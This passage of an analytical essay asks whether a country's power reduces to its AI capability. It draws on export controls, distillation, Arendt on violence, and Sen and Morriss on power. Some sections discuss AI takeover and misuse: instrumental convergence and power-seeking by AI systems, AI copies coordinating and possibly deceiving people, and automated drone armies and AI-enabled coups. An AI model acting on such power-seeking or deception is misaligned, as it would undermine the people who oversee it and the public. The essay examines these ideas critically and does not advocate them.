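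The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This comes close to admitting that buying access to a model doesn't give a state full control of it. The developer decides how to train the model and what it will refuse to do, and an army that needs regular upgrades depends on the developer's continued cooperation.

Officials can block a model much more easily than they can make unwilling researchers build a good one. The 18-day export-control order in June was aimed at foreign nationals, but in practice it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models altogether, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials can see whether a company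 has switched a model off, but it is harder for them to tell whether unwilling researchers have done their best.

The government could also turn to more willing suppliers. On May 1, it raised the number of AI companies approved for its most secret networks from one to eight. In a June memorandum, the president told agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict what the government can do with their technology. With eight suppliers of similar quality, a state can direct a great deal of AI without controlling any one of them. This would work less well if one company pulled far ahead, which is likely if the strongest arguments about accelerating AI research are right.

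China's government has more power over its companies, but it doesn't direct everything they do either. Graylin describes fierce competition between Chinese developers and says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. Chinese rules may require developers to report software flaws to the state, which could give it early access to the flaws a model finds. Ding says it is unclear which companies the rules cover and doubts that the responsible ministry could handle all the reports.

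### Models and chips that cross borders

A country's AI can also spread to its rivals. Dotterrer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI researchers publish many of their methods, and the chips are sold commercially. He estimates that open models are about three months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's cyber index put the gap at six or seven months in October, so the lag depends on the task.

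Open models cross borders in both directions. The American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the coding company Cursor built its own model on top of the same one. The United States therefore gets useful capability from models developed in China. This source could shrink if, as Anthropic believes, Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private.

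Closed models leak through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions $x_i$, records its answers $y_i$, and adjusts the new model's settings $\theta$ to make those answers as likely as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $q_\theta$ is the probability that the new model assigns to an answer. The new model's developer doesn't need to see inside the stronger model, so protecting the stronger model's files from theft doesn't stop distillation. Anthropic says Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers.

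On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not inherently illegal, although American developers' terms forbid using it to build competing models. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official calls it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

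The more modest estimate fits the other evidence better. Graylin points out that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and Dotterrer cites an analysis showing that nearly all of the roughly 200 authors behind DeepSeek's R1 model studied at Chinese universities. People with that much expertise would make progress without copying. Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because it requires a better model to learn from. A developer still needs chips to train and run the new model.

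Anthropic credits the lead in compute to companies in several democracies, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Nvidia designs its chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML supplies machines that TSMC can't replace. If each step is essential, any of these countries' governments could interrupt the supply, and none could quickly make the best chips alone. The American lead in compute therefore comes partly from alliances, which count toward $X$ in the reduction claim.

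Washington's control over finished chips is incomplete too. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting chips in Southeast Asia gets around the controls because export law covers chip sales but not remote use. In December 2025, the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Beijing then made its companies seek permission to buy it, and by the time Graylin wrote in 2026, the US commerce secretary had indicated that Nvidia had not sold any.

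## Can power be judged without asking what it is for and who accepts it?

Some philosophers and political theorists think nobody can say how powerful a country is without saying what the power is for or who goes along with it. If they are right, no quantity of any resource can determine a country's power. AI capability might then fail to determine it even in a country that had overcome every practical obstacle described so far, where ministries adopted each new model within a day, companies built whatever the government asked for, and no chips or models leaked abroad.

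### Power to do what?

An ability is always an ability to do something, such as blockade a port or vaccinate children. If power is a kind of ability, calling one country more powerful than another has no meaning until somebody names the ends. Baldwin makes a similar point about influence over other actors when he demands a scope and a domain, but this objection also covers what a country does within its own borders.

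Some comparisons escape the objection. If one country can do everything another can and more besides, it is more powerful whatever the ends. But usually each can do something the other can't, and then the comparison needs weights:

$$P_j = \sum_i w_i\, p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is country $j$'s chance of achieving end $i$ if it tries, and $w_i$ is how much that end matters. Indices of national power also need weights, but they weight resources, and researchers can test those weights against past disputes. Past disputes cannot show how much an end matters, because that depends on what somebody values. A country that wants to be left alone and a country that wants to lead its region could rank the same two rivals in opposite orders without either being wrong.

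The political theorist Peter Morriss developed this view of power in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). As Guzzini summarizes it, Morriss defines power as the capacity to effect an action, which is distinct from both the action and the resource behind it. Morriss calls the mistake of equating a power with the resource behind it the "vehicle fallacy". For example, the owner of a key is able to open a door if the key would turn the lock when tried. If somebody changes the lock, the owner loses that ability but still has the same key. Similarly, a state whose AI system can break into a rival's electrical grid loses power when the rival repairs the flaw, even though the AI has not changed.

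Morriss also distinguishes ability from "ableness". Roughly, an ability is what somebody could do in suitable conditions, and ableness is what they can do in their actual conditions. During the 18-day block on two of Anthropic's models, foreign engineers who had learned to use them kept the ability but lost the ableness. A government in a crisis needs ableness, but a country's AI scores measure something closer to ability.

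In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, Dowding (2008) replies that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if analysts measure resources relative to what others have. A bidder at an auction has power because she has more money than the other bidders, so doubling everyone's savings would not change her power. Some uses of AI are similar, such as an AI lawyer, which helps most when the other side doesn't have one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

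This reply helps the reduction claim a little, because its defenders can say that power reduces to a country's AI capability relative to its rivals'. But Dowding also concludes that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power. What a resource can do depends on what others want and which side they take. The reduction claim therefore has to account for allies, which it was supposed to leave out.

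### Turning goods into freedoms

The economist Amartya Sen made a related objection to judging people's lives by what they own. A bicycle provides transport only to someone who can ride it, on passable roads, in a society that lets them. Sen calls these personal, social and environmental conditions "conversion factors". A simplified version of his notation is

$$Q_i = \{\, f(g) : f \in F_i,\ g \in G_i \,\}.$$

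$G_i$ is the set of goods that person $i$ can get, and $F_i$ is the set of ways they can use them. Together these determine $Q_i$, the set of lives open to that person, which Sen calls their capability. In Sen's terms, AI capability is a good rather than a capability. Two pupils with the same AI tutor have different freedoms if one can ask it anything and the other shares a phone with a disapproving relative.

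AI can itself improve some of the conversion factors, for instance by reading aloud to someone who can't read, but it will probably do less about the uncle.

Sen's argument also raises the question of whose power counts as national power. A government that uses AI to spy on its citizens may widen its own options while narrowing theirs. That is a gain if "national power" means the power of the state, but it may be a loss if the term means what the nation's people are able to do.

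### Means to almost any end

Thomas Hobbes defined power without specifying its ends. In *Leviathan* (1651), he described a person's power as "present means, to obtain some future apparent good", where the good can be anything. His examples of power include riches, friends and reputation, all of which people can use to get more of the same. He thought people keep seeking more power because they can't be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more.

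The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence holds that capable agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and continuing to exist. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, and especially useful to someone who doesn't yet know their goal. Governments are often in that position because they can't predict the next crisis.

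In the formula, a resource that raised $p_{ij}$ for every end would increase a country's power under any positive weights, so nobody would need to agree on the weights. Amodei describes AI in roughly this way. In a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, he says, 10 million each could work on military strategy, making drones, intelligence and general science, with plenty left over. He expects such AI to be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. He compares a nation with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

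This is a good answer to the claim that "more power" is always meaningless. But it shows only that general-purpose means are useful for most ends, not that AI is as general-purpose as the reduction claim requires. The marines would beat the swordsmen in battle, but they might be no better at persuading the villagers to pay taxes afterwards.

AI can also make some ends harder to achieve. A state known to be able to hack any network would struggle to convince its neighbours that it hadn't hacked theirs, so it might be a worse mediator than a state that couldn't. If a government wants most of its citizens to have jobs that matter, more AI could make that harder. When two states want the same island, an equal improvement in both states' AI can't raise both states' chances of getting it.

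Amodei doubts a stronger claim based on the same reasoning, that AI systems will inevitably seek power. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls it "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" with many hidden assumptions. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei misrepresents the people he criticizes, because they don't assume that an AI has only one narrow goal. Their dispute is about what goals AI systems will have, so a government can find AI useful for most of its ends whichever of them is right.

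Hobbes is the best-known defender of the idea that power is an all-purpose means, but he also thought that the greatest human power is the combined power of many people, united by consent in one person or state. He therefore ranked power based on agreement above the power that any tool provides.

### Arendt on power and violence

The political theorist Hannah Arendt went further and made agreement part of the definition of power. In *Reflections on Violence*, the essay that became her book *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) complains that political scientists treat power, strength, force, authority and violence as near-synonyms. In her usage, power exists when people "get together and act in concert", so it depends on numbers, whereas violence depends on implements, and a few people with good weapons can inflict it on many.

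The argument against reducing power to any technology has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Implements of violence work only while people are willing to use them.
2. People's willingness to use them depends on opinion, which implements can't command.
3. So a government's weapons are only as reliable as the support behind them.

Revolutions are Arendt's main evidence. Governments have always been far better armed than their citizens, so if weapons decided the outcome, revolutions would almost never succeed. They succeed when soldiers and police stop obeying orders and their weapons pass to the rebels. In the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, this happened within hours in some places. Even slaveholders, who were outnumbered by their slaves, relied more on organized solidarity among themselves than on superior weapons.

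Arendt accepts that violence can destroy power and that a gun produces the quickest obedience. She thinks Gandhi's non-violent campaign would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. But a ruler who relies on violence loses the support of people who might have cooperated willingly. An occupying army usually looks for local collaborators as soon as it can, because ruling without them is difficult.

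Someone could object that Arendt wins the argument by definition. If "power" means acting together, no weapon can be power, but a government that wants to know whether it will get its way may not care what the word means. Arendt's case still holds because its first premise is a factual claim, and a ruler whose soldiers refuse to shoot does not get his way, however "power" is defined.

### Rulers without human enforcers

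That premise is also the one AI threatens, as Arendt herself saw. After writing that no government has ever rested on violence alone, she named robot soldiers as the one development that could change the ascendancy of power over violence. They would remove the human factor and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. She repeated the remark in *On Violence*.

*The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz's essay for the Hannah Arendt Center, considers whether drones could free a tyrant from depending on other people. They can't do so fully, because people still have to build, program and maintain the drones. But Berkowitz thinks an electrician can justify his job to himself more easily than a secret policeman can.

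In 2026 the exception became central to arguments about AI and dictatorship. In a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* that Magee quotes on The Health Care Blog, Amodei says today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders allow. He warns in a later policy essay that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* applies the same concern to civil servants and ordinary workers, since AI loyal to one person could replace them too.

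Arendt had a second reason to think violence limits itself. She believed Stalin's successors relaxed his terror partly because continuing it would have paralysed the whole country. If machines did the country's work, a ruler could tolerate a paralysed population.

Automation doesn't have to be complete to make a difference. An article on AI law enforcement in Lawfare points out that a largely automated police force needs far fewer people, so a commander has fewer officers to win over. Suppose that each person in a plot to seize power has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that somebody does is

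$$1 - 0.99^{n}.$$

With 1,000 people, exposure is almost certain. With 20, the chance is about 18%.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, give the best reply to predictions of automated repression. A system that predicts who will oppose the government has to use some threshold. If the threshold is low, the system flags many innocent people, who may come to resent the government. If it is high, real opponents escape. Because active dissidents are rare, false alarms can swamp the true ones. If a share $b$ of the population are real threats, and the system catches a share $s$ of them while wrongly flagging a share $e$ of everyone else, the proportion of flagged people who are real threats is

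$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + e\,(1-b)}.$$

If one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat and a system for detecting threats is 99% accurate, about 99% of the people it flags are innocent. Citizens also change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials manipulate the data to please their superiors. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest.

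Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible. That is true if "perfect" means free of errors, but a ruler can survive many errors. Better AI could also reduce them. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, about 91% of the people it flagged would be real threats.

A government can also scan selected districts instead of everyone. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) reports that cameras in some African cities cluster where opposition parties organize, not where crime is highest. If one person in 100 in such a district is a real threat, about half the people flagged by the same 99% accurate system will be real threats. The cameras may suppress protest even if the system is inaccurate, because organizers who know that the state can identify them may call off a protest before police need to act.

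Iran provides better evidence that rulers still need people. The government had installed AI cameras to catch women breaking the dress code, but many women kept defying it. In January 2026, protesters filled the streets in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, killing perhaps more than 30,000 people. The regime needed people willing to shoot because surveillance wasn't enough, which supports Arendt's first premise for the technology of early 2026. But it is weak evidence about a future in which robots could do the shooting.

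*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because "machine loyalty" is no loyalty at all and automation will create a mass of redundant, angry citizens. But a ruler needs machines, like rifles, to be reliable, so their lack of loyalty is a problem only if they behave unpredictably. If their developers can make them reliable, the ruler then needs the developers' cooperation.

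Developers could also design the machines to refuse some orders. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to be accountable to courts and legislatures, perhaps through an off switch or training. A robot that refused an illegal order would provide the same check as a soldier who did. Whether machines free rulers from their reliance on others therefore depends partly on people's choices, and rulers may be able to influence who makes those choices.

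Propaganda may be a more serious threat to Arendt's position than robots. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools of repression from Amodei's essay, including propaganda tailored to each person over years. A ruler with a robot army can do without people's support, but successful propaganda would win that support, giving the ruler what Arendt calls power even though AI had produced it. However, people can fake their support for a government, and fake support can vanish as soon as they discover how many others were faking too.

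### Power that nobody holds

Arendt's power belongs to a group. Other theorists describe kinds of power that don't belong to anyone. Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, define power by its effects on actors' capacity to control their own fate. Those effects can come from what actors do to each other or from the social relations that make them the actors they are. In each case, the connection can be direct or diffuse. That gives four kinds of power, here with possible AI examples added:

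| Kind of power | How it works | Barnett and Duvall's example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | One actor directly controls another's actions or circumstances | A bombing campaign, including its unintended victims | A supplier cuts off a customer's model |
| Institutional | Actors affect distant others through rules and procedures | The UN's agenda leaves out women's rights for decades | A few states write the safety standards that all exporters must meet |
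| Structural | Two social positions define each other and what each can do | Capital and labour | Some countries train models, and others label data for them |
| Productive | Shared categories determine what people find normal or possible | The label "rogue state" | The label "AI superpower" |

A state can own the means of compulsory power, but institutional power is harder to own because rules often outlast the actors who wrote them and have effects those actors never intended. Dowding mentions that in American state supreme courts where judges vote in order of seniority, decisions go with the first voters more often than in those where judges vote in reverse or random order. The rule favours senior judges even though it gives them no extra votes.

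Structural power comes from social positions and productive power from shared meanings, so nobody possesses either. An employer is an employer only because other people are employees, and no government alone decides what "rogue state" means. If national power includes the advantages a country gets from such positions and meanings, it can't be a function of AI capability, because those advantages depend on what other people do and believe.

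A defender of the reduction claim can reply that the claim concerns a state's ability to get the outcomes it wants, whereas Barnett and Duvall have expanded "power" to cover nearly everything that helps or hinders anyone. Guzzini discusses a version of this complaint, which is that inferring power from rewards is a mistake (the "benefit fallacy"). A free-rider, for example, may benefit from an arrangement and still have no control over it. Guzzini answers that an analysis of power in a social system can't sensibly ignore how that system favours some members, even if they didn't cause it to.

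The reply about changing the subject answers part of the objection, because a lucky position isn't the same as an ability. But positions and categories also affect ordinary bargaining. If most governments come to see buying Chinese models as a security risk, American companies win contracts that a comparison of the models wouldn't predict.

Better AI could give the companies that train it, and perhaps their governments, a new kind of influence over shared meanings. If hundreds of millions of people ask the same few models what happened in a war, the models' wording may affect what seems normal to say about it. The companies and governments still couldn't control how people use the answers.

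In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans apply this social view to the technology itself. They argue that people should stop thinking of large models as intelligent agents and instead compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Each of these lets people use information that many others have produced. A price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, and a language model summarizes and reorganizes what many people have written.

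On this view, a country doesn't own the knowledge in its models the way it owns a tank, since much of that knowledge came from people in other countries. A model's effects also depend on the institutions that grow up around it, as was true of print, which helped both churches and the people who broke away from them.

"Summarizing" seems too weak a word for what AI does, given OpenAI's 2026 solutions to open mathematical problems. But AI can produce new knowledge and still be a social technology, since markets also produce knowledge that no trader had. The description fits AI agents less well when they pursue goals for long periods with little supervision, because they then do some of an official's work as well as a library's.

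### Intelligence and authority

Whether AI could take over an official's power as well as their work depends on where that power comes from. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, then realizing that by this definition Stalin might be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, since physicists don't run the world.

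Patel concludes that power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Current AI training rewards skills such as coding, which don't bring that sort of authority.

This objection works better against the fear that one brilliant AI will outwit everybody than against the reduction claim. Patel himself thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who built high-pressure steam engines, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and became an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways. A country could therefore gain a lot of power from AI that had no authority of its own, because its government and companies already have authority.

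One commenter on Patel's essay replies that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could work together without the politics that human groups need, and could combine a physicist's understanding of the world with a politician's understanding of people. This would reduce the need for authority among the copies. They would still need it to direct people outside the group, unless they could deceive those people, pay them or do without them.

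Lindsay (2025), who wrote with Goldfarb about prediction and judgment in war, makes a deeper objection in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. The paper borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's 1979 remark that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". On this view, judgment requires commitments. Language models can't make real moral or institutional ones, and they have nothing at stake in a war that people are prepared to die in. So judgment remains a human job, however much of the observing and shooting machines take over.

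Lindsay also gives approximately zero chance that one system will exceed people in all areas of cognition by 2041. That forecast doesn't follow from Haugeland's remark, because a system might do every intellectual task better than people without caring about any of those tasks. Progress since Lindsay wrote has also made such a confident forecast look worse. The remark is more important as a claim about trust. People often rely on someone because that person would be ashamed to let them down, or would suffer if they did.

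But people also trust things that have no feelings. A company can't be ashamed, yet banks lend to it because courts can enforce the contract and its managers can lose their jobs. AI agents that don't care about anything could similarly earn enough trust to hold delegated authority, through a long record of reliable work, inspections, insurance, and a person or company that is liable for their mistakes.

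In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but he kept legal responsibility for it. A supplier who accepted one of its decisions would have been accepting the government's authority, not the software's.

A case that Guzzini takes from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz shows why the difference can matter. A sentry points a gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder is a soldier, he may stop because soldiers obey sentries, not because of the gun. A robot sentry could replace the gun perfectly, but it would replace the sentry's authority only if soldiers came to treat its orders as binding.

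### What would hold for any AI

Several of these objections depend on what AI can do now. Patel's point about coding skills would be weaker if developers trained models to lead organizations and people accepted the models as leaders. Lindsay's would be weaker if AI systems developed real commitments, or if institutions learned to work without such commitments. Anastasopoulos and Lian rely partly on error rates that could fall. Arendt's argument that rulers need enforcers would fail if reliable robots could do the enforcing and maintain one another.

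Judging power requires saying what it is for, whatever the technology. If a superintelligence could achieve almost anything, the weight given to each aim might not matter when comparing its owner with everyone else. But two states with superintelligences would still have conflicting aims, and neither machine could work out which aims should count for more without relying on somebody's values. Having a resource would also still differ from having an ability, even if the owner rarely failed to turn the resource into the ability.

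Barnett and Duvall's structural and productive power would also remain, because the social positions and shared meanings they depend on involve more than one party. An AI could manipulate the other parties, but it couldn't make its owner a creditor unless someone else was a debtor.

Some of a state's goals also consist of other people's free agreement. A state might want other countries to recognize its borders as just, or to choose it as a mediator because they trust it. It could use AI to deserve that agreement, fake it, or force people to say they agree. If it forces them, it doesn't have their free agreement, however capable its AI is. The more goals of this kind a state has, the more this limits its power. A state that wants to lead an alliance needs much more free agreement than one that wants only territory and oil.
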